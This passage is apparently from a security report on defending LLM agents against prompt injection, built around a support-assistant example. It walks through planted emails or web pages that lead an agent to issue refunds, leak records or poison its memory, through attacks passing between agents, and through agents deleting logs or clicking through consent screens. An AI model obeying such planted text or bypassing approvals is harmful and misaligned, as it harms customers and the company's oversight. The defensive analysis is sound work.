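Now suppose the company splits the work between two sessions. The first has no tools. It reads each email and fills in a form with two fields, an order number and a complaint type chosen from a fixed list. The software checks that the order belongs to the sender, then starts the second session, which handles the complaint but can open only the sender's record. The software has to identify the sender by something more reliable than the email's text, since anyone can type another customer's name.

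| Operation | Before | After, through email | After, through a web page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read customer records | All 8,000 | The sender's own | The record of whichever customer the case concerns |
| Search documents | 6,000 | Only the policy for the chosen complaint type | 6,000 |
| Send email | To any address | To the sender | To any address |
| Issue refunds | Up to $500 each, on any order | Up to $500 each, on the sender's orders | Up to $500 each, on the current customer's orders |
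| Save notes or memories | Any text | The two form fields | Any text |

The changes reduce the number of records reachable through the email route from 8,000 to one. Most of what the sender could still obtain, such as an undeserved refund, they could also have obtained by lying to a human clerk.

This result depends on the form. If the reading session passed on a free-text summary instead, a planted instruction could remain in it and influence the second session. Access would still be limited to one customer record, but the sender could again cause searches of 6,000 documents and emails to any address. Removing tools from the part that reads the mail achieves little if its output can carry the attacker's words to a part that still has tools.

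The last column shows what the company has overlooked. The second session still opens web pages, for example to check a courier's tracking information. A planted page could lead it to search the internal documents and email them to a stranger, along with the current customer's record. The attacker cannot choose which customer that is, but the same page may affect every case in which the assistant opens it.

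Memory makes this route more dangerous. If the second session saves a note based on the planted page, later sessions will read the note while they have other customers' records open. Over several months, the attacker could again reach many of the 8,000 records, one at a time. A company that fixed only the email route would probably believe it had solved the problem.

### What a review by component finds

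Security engineers more often use STRIDE, which Kohnfelder and Garg introduced at Microsoft, according to *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of threat modelling methods. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Engineers usually begin by drawing a *data-flow diagram*, which has only four kinds of element: processes, data stores, data flows, and external entities such as people or outside programs (*Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling*, 2026). They then check each element, or each interaction between elements, for each kind of threat.

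On the support assistant, such a review would find real problems:

- *Spoofing*: an intruder uses a copy of the assistant's key.
- *Tampering*: someone changes the amount of a refund on its way to the payment system.
- *Repudiation*: the employee and the assistant share a login, so either could deny having issued a refund.
- *Information disclosure*: the index returns documents that the employee may not open.
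- *Denial of service*: a flood of messages uses up the budget for the model.
- *Elevation of privilege*: a flaw lets the assistant's account issue refunds above its limit.

A refund triggered by a planted email can pass all six checks at the payment system. The call comes from the right account, nobody has altered it, the log records it and the amount is below $500. *TRACE* criticises STRIDE for not covering who the actor is or whether anyone authorised the action. This is slightly too harsh, because elevation of privilege is by definition an authorisation failure. But reviewers normally apply that category to the calling account, and the assistant's account is allowed to issue refunds.

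The mailbox can escape notice in a similar way. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) describes how STRIDE matches diagram elements with typical threats, such as data stores with information disclosure. A reviewer who follows that match will check who can read the mailbox. Tampering doesn't fit the planted email well either, because the customer who sends it uses the mailbox as the company intended.

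Which attacks a review covers depends on where the reviewer draws the trust boundaries. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applied STRIDE to a healthcare system with eight trust zones. It treated flows between zones as possible attack paths and assumed that flows within a zone were secure, though it also listed prompt injection separately. If a company put its assistant and its payment system in the same zone, that assumption would exclude the refund call from the review.

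*ASTRIDE* (2025) adds AI-specific threats to STRIDE's six categories, arguing that traditional frameworks do not effectively capture prompt injection. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) keeps the original six and treats planted text as a form of tampering. For each threat, it records the data that crosses a boundary and the privileged operation that follows. This record seems more useful than a seventh category called "prompt injection", which would remind reviewers that the threat exists but still leave them to trace the text to a privileged operation, such as a refund, to find out how much harm it could do.

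The company can also combine a component review with a reach calculation. The review is better at finding stolen keys, missing logs and badly configured accounts, none of which appear in the calculation. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies call component-level analysis insufficient for agents, because risks often emerge from interactions between parts that work correctly. They recommend STPA-Sec, which starts with the losses an organisation wants to prevent and looks for the commands that could lead to them. For the support assistant, the analysis would start with an undeserved refund and work back to the email.

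### Two quick tests

Developers who want a quick test that doesn't require drawing graphs can check whether an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent all three, because an attacker can then easily get it to hand over the data. A single tool may provide all three. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read problem reports from the public, open private code repositories and publish proposed changes.

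Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

*Changing state* means making a lasting change, such as issuing a refund or deleting a file. If a task needs all three properties, Meta requires a person's approval or another reliable check. Both tests correctly flag the original support assistant, but each misclassifies some other design.

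| Design | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What an outsider could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original support assistant | Flagged | Flagged | Leaked records and refunds |
| Agent that reads web forms and issues refunds, but sees no private data and sends no messages | Not flagged | Flagged, if the payment system is "sensitive" | Refunds of up to $500 each |
| Agent that reads public comments and edits the company's public help pages | Not flagged | Not flagged | False instructions on the company's own website |

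The refund agent has no private data to leak, so the trifecta is incomplete, yet anyone who can fill in the form may be able to take money. Willison designed the trifecta test for data theft, and in *New prompt injection papers* he accepted that it does not cover attacks that change something. He welcomed Meta's rule because it covers those attacks.

He then found a gap in Meta's rule, objecting in a forum comment (as simonw) that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe. The help-page agent has this combination. It has no access to confidential data, but a planted comment could make it publish a false payment phone number, which customers might call.

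Meta could reply that the rule covers only the most serious consequences of prompt injection. It lists misinformation in an agent's response as a less serious consequence and describes the rule as a supplement to narrow permissions. Meta could also count the help pages as a sensitive system, in which case the rule would flag this agent. But if a system counts as sensitive whenever changing it could cause harm, agents with property C will often have property B too, and the rule becomes much less simple.

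Meta applies the rule to each session, which creates a problem when an agent keeps notes between sessions. An agent might read a web page and save a note in one session, then use the note in another that has private data and can send email. If the developer trusts the agent's own notes, each session may appear to have only two properties. The developer has to keep counting the note as untrusted input, as the fifth step of the reach calculation does.

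Meta also allows an agent to change its properties during a session. In its example, an agent browses the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This can prevent a leak, but the text from the internet is still in the prompt, so the switch is safe only if the agent also cannot change anything important in those systems.

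Both tests work well as a first screen, particularly for someone connecting ready-made tools without a security team. Neither measures how large the damage could be, so an assistant that can read one customer's record gets the same result as one that can read 8,000.

### How official lists classify these risks

In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, published joint guidance on AI agents. They sort the risks into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Privilege risks include agents with more access than they need, and attackers who steal an agent's credentials or impersonate it. The agencies also put the confused deputy in this class.

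The guidance puts prompt injection mainly under behaviour, next to agents that deceive people or pursue their goals in unexpected ways. The two classes overlap more than this arrangement suggests. In one scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software updates. An insider asks the agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes the logs. The guidance files this under behaviour, although the agent could delete the logs only because it had permission to do so at the request of someone outside the privileged IT group.

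A scenario in the privilege chapter also shows this connection. An organisation gives a procurement agent wide access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses and can then change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out the actions. If an organisation gave the privilege chapter to its identity team and the behaviour chapter to its AI team, it could easily leave neither team responsible for such an attack.

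The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data or systems. By that standard, the original support assistant should not be in use, since it handles personal data and money.

OWASP, a non-profit project that publishes widely used lists of security risks, divides the subject more finely. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) introduced its 2026 list for agents in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. The list has separate entries for an attacker changing the agent's goal (ASI01), the agent misusing legitimate tools (ASI02), and identity and privilege abuse (ASI03). Sotiropoulos et al. give EchoLeak as an example of ASI01.

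Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes ASI03 as a case in which an agent inherits more authority than it should have. In his example, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token, which leaks to a less privileged agent during a task handoff between them. An attacker then sends a request to the second agent, which uses the token to make a private repository public or delete it.

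Under this description, a $400 refund caused by a planted email counts as ASI01 and ASI02. ASI03 does not clearly apply, because the assistant's account has only the permissions the company meant to give it. A company could pass a review of ASI03 and still let any stranger use all of those permissions through the assistant.

Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's guide, interprets the entry more broadly to include agents that exceed their instructions while staying within their permissions. It also argues that identity limits the damage from the other risks, since a misled agent can do only what its credentials allow. The second point is sound and is a good reason to assess the three entries together. The broader definition is less helpful because it groups agents that have too many permissions with agents that have the right permissions but the wrong instructions, and these problems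 need different fixes.

### Whether to assume the worst

The reach calculation assumes that the model follows every instruction in the planted text. This is David C's worst-case rule, which treats the attacker as having direct access to the agent's tools. Under this rule, an attacker could reach 8,000 customer records and up to $4 million in refunds through the original assistant, whichever model the company uses.

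One obvious objection to assuming that every model will obey planted instructions is that models differ. In published tests, some almost never obeyed them, while others obeyed every time. A company that assumes the worst of all models will have a threat model that doesn't reflect the lower risk of a more resistant one. The rule also gives little help with setting priorities, since almost any useful assistant that reads email can perform some dangerous operation. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend rating each action by likelihood as well as by impact and reversibility.

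However, the company has no good estimate of the likelihood. It depends on the attacker, who can adapt the text to the defence, as Nasr and colleagues did. Suppose an attacker sends 200 emails, each of which could cause one $500 refund, and nobody intervenes. The expected loss is

200 × probability of success × $500

This comes to $100 at a probability of 0.1%, $1,000 at 1%, and $40,000 at 40%. By contrast, the number of customer records the assistant can open does not depend on the attacker's skill, and the company can look it up.

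Published success rates also don't measure the company's risk. Surapani and colleagues point out that no standard benchmark scores a defence by the authority an attacker could reach. A test may count an unwanted reply and the export of a whole database as one success each, so multiplying its success rate by the company's largest possible loss would not give a meaningful figure.

Losses the company cannot reverse strengthen the case for the worst-case rule. Willison calls stopping 95% of attacks a failing grade in web security. Surapani and colleagues argue that a failure rate of a few percent may be acceptable for text quality but not for an irreversible action, because the attacker can try again. They do see a use for risk scores, which can reflect the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and the presence of untrusted text. An otherwise permitted action might require a person's approval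 if its score is high, but a low score should never override a fixed prohibition.

The company can use both approaches if it applies them to different decisions. It could decide that no email may cause the assistant to send one customer's record to another person. This prohibition has to hold even when the model follows all of the attacker's instructions, so the worst-case rule is the right one. For a $20 refund on the sender's own order, the company can use ordinary fraud figures, which are a reasonable guide to how many false claims it will face.

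Likelihood also helps in comparing writers. In the original design, a stranger and a policy manager have the same reach, but the company should deal with the stranger's email first because anyone can send an email, while only three managers can edit the policy. The company can judge that difference with some confidence, but it cannot reliably judge how likely a future attack is to fool the model.

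## Limiting what a misled agent can do

If a prohibition has to hold even when the model follows instructions in a planted email, the company must enforce it outside the model. David C likewise recommends that developers constrain the system's actions with ordinary code, and not just try to keep malicious text away from the model.

These controls fall into two groups. *Authority checks* compare each call with rules that the model cannot change. They guarantee that the software carries out only permitted calls, whatever text led the model to write them, but a permitted call may still be a mistake. *Influence tracking* follows outside text through the system and restricts which actions it can affect. If the company has labelled the text correctly, tracking guarantees that a stranger's text cannot determine certain actions or values, but it cannot establish whether the text is true.

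### Offering a tool and authorising a call

Developers usually control an agent by choosing its tools. Mellafe Zuvic calls this *capability gating* and distinguishes it from *per-call authorization*, which examines the values in each call. By offering the refund tool, the company decides that the assistant may issue refunds, but not whether it may refund $400 on a particular order. Checking the call against the tool's *schema*, the description of the fields it expects, does not show whether that refund should be allowed, because a thief's account number has the same format as anyone else's.

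Mellafe Zuvic searched the public code of three widely used toolkits for a mandatory check on values between the model's call and its execution. None of them has one by default:

- *LangChain* and its companion *LangGraph* look up the tool by name, usually check the format of the values, and run it. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but such a function's return value does not reliably stop the call.
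- *LlamaIndex* checks that the named tool exists and runs it with the model's values. If the tool does not exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and does not treat it as a security event.
- The *Stripe Agent Toolkit*, which connects agents to a payment service, lets developers restrict the kinds of action and the permissions of the key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency and customer that the model supplies.

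Developers can add their own checks or ask a person to approve calls. The audit covers particular versions of the public code, and Stripe's own servers may check more. Mellafe Zuvic therefore reports a design that leaves the decision to the developer, not a vulnerability in the formal sense. A developer may see a list of permitted tools and mistakenly assume that the toolkit also checks how the model uses them.

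### ScopeGate and a refused payout

ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own program, sits between the model and the tools. In the demonstration, a prepared call stands in for the output of a misled model. It asks to replace the account that receives a merchant's payouts with the attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate applies its checks in this order:

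1. *Scope*: The tool must be on the operator's list. The payout tool is on it, so the call passes.
2. *Authorization*: Restricted values must be on their lists of approved values. The only approved account is the merchant's own, so ScopeGate refuses the call here and the tool never runs.
3. *Money ceiling*: For payments and refunds, the amount must be a real number between zero and a fixed limit.
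4. *Idempotency*: For tools that require it, the surrounding software must supply a key that identifies the operation, which helps to stop accidental or malicious repeats.
5. *Default*: ScopeGate allows a call only if it passes every check, and treats any error as a refusal.

Mellafe Zuvic then tested ScopeGate with 48 prepared attempts to bypass these checks, including invisible characters, look-alike letters and odd amounts. ScopeGate blocked them all. An earlier version had accepted an amount of "NaN", a special value meaning "not a number". Computers treat the comparison "NaN is greater than the limit" as false, so a check that blocks only amounts above the limit lets NaN through.

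In a second test, an attacking model had 40 tries and received the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate refused all of them. Nine other tries were malformed, and two produced harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed.

The same researcher wrote the program and the tests, and 40 tries is not many. However, ScopeGate is fixed code with no language model in it, so an attacker cannot persuade it and has to find a value that it handles wrongly, as it once did with NaN. The evidence on usefulness is weaker. ScopeGate wrongly refused none of ten legitimate calls, but ten calls are too few to show much about how it would handle a busy company's varied work.

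A harmful call still gets through if its values are permitted. For example, a $500 ceiling doesn't block a $499 refund for a parcel that arrived. The published checks also keep no running total across calls. Surapani and colleagues name two main unresolved gaps in authorization for agents: limits on the combined effect of many calls, and enforcement while the agent is running.

### Tokens limited to one task

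A token limited to one task can be narrower than ScopeGate's rules, which can stay the same for every customer. For the missing parcel, the token might permit reading only customer 4417's record and refunding only her order. NIST points to *Rich Authorization Requests*, an OAuth extension that, unlike an ordinary scope, can express such details.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, measured what such a token changes. Five small open models worked through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, each with a planted instruction outside the user's task. Hagverdiyev recorded the call a model made after reading the instruction and submitted that same call under four arrangements, one with a broad token and three with versions of a token limited to the task's actions and resources. If the model had been run again for each token, a difference in results might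 have come from the model making a different choice.

The models chose 2,054 calls outside their tasks. With the broad token, 1,649 of them ran, and the rest failed for other reasons. The limited tokens let none run and blocked no permitted calls. Two of the limited versions added sender binding or a separate program for policy decisions, but neither addition reduced the harm further.

Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correctly enforced limit should produce zero, so this result is unsurprising. The experiment is more useful for separating a model being misled from its mistake having an effect, which most tests count as one event. The models were just as easily misled with the limited token, but their mistakes had no effect on the simulated systems. After a refusal, the models made a safe next move in 54% to 100% of cases, depending on the model, though this does not mean that they finished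 the task.

In an earlier pilot, an agent paid the same legitimate bill twice. Each payment had the right action and the right resource, so the token permitted both. To prevent this, the receiving system has to record how many payments the task allows and how many the agent has already made.

### Who sets the limits

Hagverdiyev wrote the limits for each scenario by hand. A company with thousands of requests a day has to derive them automatically, without letting untrusted text influence the result. Otherwise, a planted email could widen the limits and then cause the harmful call. Mellafe Zuvic therefore insists that no part of a policy come from a model's output, even output produced in advance. If a model compiled the list of approved payout accounts from suppliers' emails, an attacker could get an account onto the list by sending an email.

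Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose a less strict solution called PAuth, in which each receiving server derives its own limits from the user's task. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account:

1. Chase's server uses a language model to translate the task into the call it should expect, a payment to Citi of the Citi balance divided by four.
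2. The agent requests the balance. Citi returns $400 in a signed *envelope*, which records the value and how Citi produced it.
3. The agent asks Chase to pay $100 and passes on the envelope.
4. Chase verifies the signature and the arithmetic, and makes the payment. If the agent asks for $101 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

A fixed scope could not express this limit, because nobody knows the amount before Citi replies. A general ceiling would not be enough either, because an agent that should pay $100 could pay $499 under a $500 ceiling.

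In tests, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered calls. Hagverdiyev points out that "blocked" means the server asked the user for permission. The 100 tasks had been reworded. With the original wording, only 71 went through without a question to the user.

Mellafe Zuvic's ban would exclude PAuth, since a model writes the limits. The main reason for the ban is that planted text that causes a harmful call could also corrupt the limits. PAuth's translating model works from the user's task, so it avoids this problem unless the user pastes a stranger's text into the task or somebody has tampered with the model. Sharma and colleagues assume that the user reviews every task carefully before submitting it.

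The support assistant would be a difficult case for PAuth because the instruction "Deal with the message from customer 4417" mentions neither a refund nor an amount. The payment system would probably have to ask the employee. PAuth also trusts each server to report its own data correctly. If a user asks an agent to pay a supplier's invoice and the supplier's server returns an inflated amount, the payment still matches the task exactly.

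### Human approval

Many of these designs ask a person to decide when the rules do not determine whether a call is allowed. The person has to answer somewhere the agent cannot reach, since browser agents have clicked through consent screens themselves. The bigger practical problem is the number of questions. NIST warns of *consent fatigue*, in which people click "allow" without reading so that they can continue working. It compares this with an attack in which thieves send login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one. Sharma and colleagues expect users who face a stream of technical calls to switch on automatic approval, which removes the protection.

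NIST also warns about requests for information from users. MCP lets an agent ask the user for further input, and a misled agent could use this to request a password. The protocol's documentation advises against requesting sensitive information this way. NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce interruptions.

Approval works best for rare actions with serious consequences. An employee who has to approve every $15 refund will probably stop reading the requests, but she may look closely if she sees only the two a week that exceed $300. Even then, she has little chance of spotting a false claim if the window shows only a name and an amount. The missing parcel is plausible, the customer is real and the refund is within policy, so even a conscientious employee may approve it.

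### Privileges that drop with the text

The first family of controls applies regardless of why the model wrote a call. The rule that David C passes on takes the reason into account: when a model processes information from a party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party".

Kenneth Biba described a similar rule for ordinary programs in the 1970s, known as the *low-water-mark policy*. Every program and file has an integrity level, which ranks how far the system trusts it. A program that reads a less trusted file falls to that file's level and can no longer change anything ranked higher:

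new level = min(program's level, file's level)

Privileges do not form a single scale, so for an agent the minimum becomes an overlap. If P is the set of things the assistant may currently do and W is what the author of the text may do, then

new P = P ∩ W

After the assistant reads an email from customer 4417, it can do only what she can do, such as look up her own order. If it then reads an email from customer 4418 in the same session, it keeps only the permissions that both customers have, which may only allow it to read the public help pages. The assistant regains the lost permissions only in a new session with an empty prompt.

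This guarantees that no one can use planted text to do anything they could not have done directly. But it also prevents the assistant from issuing a refund after reading a customer's complaint. The company could give customers a right to a refund under certain conditions, but then a customer could get the money by lying about those conditions. A forged sender address would also leave the assistant with the wrong person's privileges.

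### Design patterns for agents

Most later designs avoid the drop by keeping outside text away from the model that chooses the actions. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from a principle close to David C's rule. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to build agents on this principle, each of which leaves an attacker some influence:

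| Pattern | How it works | What planted text may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results. | Lead to an unsuitable choice, if the text is part of the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data. | Change the body of an email that the plan includes |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no. | Get a false invoice counted as a real one |
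| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools. | Supply a wrong value, such as the attacker's address |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and uses other models to read text. | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message once the model has turned it into a query. | Influence the query itself |

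The patterns deliberately make agents less versatile. A customer service chatbot built as an action selector might do little more than return a link to the customer's last order or to the password settings. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this because they think general-purpose agents are unlikely to be able to offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, follows the fifth pattern and adds labels to the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes a later extension, explains why the labels are necessary. Separating the two models protects the choice of actions, but an attacker may still manipulate the data in a correctly chosen call. For the support assistant, CaMeL could work like this:

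1. The planning model reads the employee's request and the tool descriptions, but no email. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email from customer 4417, extracts the order number, looks up the courier's record, issues a refund if the courier recorded no delivery, and sends a reply.
2. An *interpreter*, ordinary software that executes the program, stores the email in a variable. The planning model never reads it.
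3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the order number.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. When it computes a new value from others, it carries these records over.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the records with the company's policy. It could refuse, for example, to email part of a customer's record to anyone who may not read that record.

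An instruction in the email to export the customer database has no effect, because the program contains no such step. The email can still influence which of the program's branches runs. Here the refund depends on the courier's record, but if the planning model had written "refund if the customer reports a missing parcel", a false report would be enough to trigger it.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes *branch steering*, in which an attacker supplies false content that triggers a valid but harmful branch of the approved plan. The problem is worse for agents that operate a graphical interface. A company can write a policy for refunds, but a click has no fixed meaning until the software establishes what is on the screen.

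### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes. FIDES gives every piece of data two labels, one for whether it is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

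In one of their examples, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, to create the calendar event:

1. The agent fetches the emails. FIDES hides the untrusted text in variables and gives the planning model only their names.
2. The planning model asks a second model, without tools, whether the emails contain a meeting request. The answer must be yes or no.
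3. The planning model reads the answer. A single yes or no cannot carry an instruction, so the policy may still permit important actions afterwards.
4. The second model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planning model calls the calendar tool with that variable, and FIDES checks the labels before the call runs.

The planning model can also open a variable and read the untrusted text directly, but then the whole conversation becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks most important actions. This is the low-water-mark rule again, except that the model can often avoid triggering it.

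Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when it was not under attack, and the number of attacks that succeeded in a separate test. The attack counts leave out cases the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
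| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without label checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The second row shows how much the low-water-mark rule reduces task completion when the agent cannot hide text. FIDES recovers much of the loss except in travel, where most tools are allowed to run on untrusted data anyway and the variables mainly confused GPT-4o. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

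The results of zero successful attacks depend on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues knew in advance which fields the AgentDojo attacks use and marked them all as untrusted. A company has to work out for itself which fields an attacker could use, and a single field wrongly marked as trusted could let an attack through. The tested version also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, so the results do not measure that mechanism.

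Some of the tasks fail for a reason that a better model cannot fix. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks the payment because untrusted text led to it. Its labels don't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one, so the company has to refuse both, trust both or ask someone.

The remaining attacks can work without changing the plan. A planted email can make the second model return an empty summary. A stranger can send a false meeting request and get an event added to the calendar, because a single "yes" is enough. A false refund claim could succeed in the same way if the policy allowed refunds after a yes-or-no answer.

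### Results since 2025

Later work found gaps where these systems pass data to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked them to summarize job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent included the summary in its request to a third agent. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

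Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving planner reads only the instructions. In a wider benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The original design therefore has a gap, but few of the benchmark's attacks exploited it. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any data policies, so these figures mainly concern attacks that add or change actions. Agents finished fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss was modest for the strongest of the five models.

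Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL's labels can miss a leak. For example, a program might set a variable to "rich" and change it to "not rich" only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change and CaMeL does not mark the variable as secret, although its value reveals that the balance is not low. An attacker would find it difficult to get such a program written when the planning model reads no outside text, but the model could write one by accident.

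Garby and colleagues then built a system with computer-checked proofs that labels spread correctly through any program written in it. Attacks on their agent, RANDORI, succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs on AgentDojo's banking tasks. RANDORI completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and turning those checks on roughly halved CaMeL's total. The proofs assume that the initial labels are correct, so they do not solve the problem of assigning them, which Costa and colleagues avoided by choosing labels to fit the benchmark.

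Influence tracking can also reduce the number of approvals. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents. It requires the protected agent to work alone, but in practice an unprotected agent would need a person to approve every important action. They built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES and gave the planning model information about the labels and policies, so that it could plan around them. With the o3-mini model, the share of AgentDojo tasks that an agent finished without any approval was:

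- 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needs approval for every important action
- 50.1% for FIDES
- 59.1% for PRUDENTIA

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of text, which makes it trusted from then on. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. This reduces fatigue but makes a mistaken approval more harmful. If an attacker wrote the ninth job and the user does not read that far, the agent will carry it out with full permissions. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that users would reject every attack they were asked about, which consent fatigue makes doubtful.

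### Adoption

Products still rely heavily on user approvals. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues named OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use agent and GitHub Copilot as agents that ask for confirmation before important actions. Copilot's chat assistant in the Visual Studio Code editor runs read-only calls by itself and asks the user to approve the rest. Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES, but the results for FIDES, CaMeL and their successors come from benchmarks, not from everyday use in companies.

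Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources from 2023 to 2026 and found few documented deployments that reliably trace each important action to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. Authority checks are probably easier to start with than influence tracking, because a company can add a list of approved accounts and a maximum payment amount to one payment tool without rebuilding the agent. To track influence, the company has to label every source and preserve the labels through each tool, saved note and message between agents.

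## What logs show when a valid identity is misused

Suppose an employee asks the support assistant to deal with the message from customer 4417, whose parcel has in fact arrived. A planted note in her email leads the model to skip the courier's record and refund $180 to her card. The amount is within the assistant's limit, so nothing outside the model refuses the call. Three systems log what happened:

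| System | Log entry | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity provider, which issues the assistant's tokens | 10:02:11, support assistant, token for the payment service, issued | The assistant's program proved its identity. |
| Payment service | 10:02:14, support assistant, refund of $180 on the customer's order, accepted | The account had permission and the amount was within the limit. |
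| The agent's own software | 10:02:03 to 10:02:19, session started by the employee; read email, looked up customer, issued refund, sent reply; no errors | The model called these tools in this order. |

Every entry is accurate. A refund for a parcel that really was lost would leave the same entries in the first two logs, and the third would differ by perhaps one extra call to look up the delivery. An alarm for failed logins, refused permissions or malformed calls would not go off.

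None of the logs contains the email's text or links it to the refund. The email is probably still in the mailbox, but the model also read the customer's record, the refund policy and perhaps a saved note, and any of these could have prompted the call.

*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) describes a similar case in which GPT-Researcher, an open-source agent, produced a report with false information. The agent's log listed the task, the research plan, the web pages it had opened and its requests to the model provider. From this, an analyst could rule out a model error and manipulated web pages, so the remaining explanation was a poisoned document in the knowledge base. But the log did not identify the document, and such a knowledge base may contain hundreds.

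### Attribution and non-repudiation

*Attribution* means linking an action to the person, organisation or program responsible for it. *Non-repudiation* means that whoever authorised or performed an action cannot credibly deny it later.

If five programs share one API key, the log doesn't show which of them issued a refund, and the team behind each program can plausibly deny having issued it. Letting an assistant use an employee's login is arguably worse, because the log then seems to identify the employee with certainty even when the assistant acted. The employee may get the blame for a refund she never wanted, or she may issue a fraudulent one herself and blame the assistant.

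Giving the agent a separate identity and naming it in the token's "act" entry solves this part of the problem. But Surapani and colleagues distinguish two kinds of non-repudiation: proof that the holder of a particular key made the call, and proof that a person understood and intended it. A digital signature can provide only the first, because the employee approved only a general task and the model chose the refund. They argue that more cryptography cannot supply the second. A company can have a person confirm important actions, or try to prove that an action necessarily falls within the original instruction.

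The term *attribution gap* refers to calls made with a valid login that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. In a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a human sponsor in all environments.

### What an adequate record contains

To investigate the refund, the company needs one record that brings together the following:

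| Field | For the refund |
|---|---|
| User | The employee who typed the request |
| Agent | The support assistant, with its model, prompt version and an identifier for this run |
| Delegation | The permissions she passed on, and every agent between her and the call |
| Task | Her request, word for word |
| Call | The tool, order number, amount, card and result |
| Policy decision | Allowed under the $500 rule, with no approval required |
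| Sources | Everything in the prompt when the model wrote the call, including the email and any saved notes |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains. For example, if the log leaves out read-only calls, the company can't check a rule that the assistant must consult the courier before every refund. The paper also recommends that logs include blocked attempts, retries and approvals. Without these records, an email that the agent sent at the first attempt may look the same as one that it reworded after a policy check stopped it.

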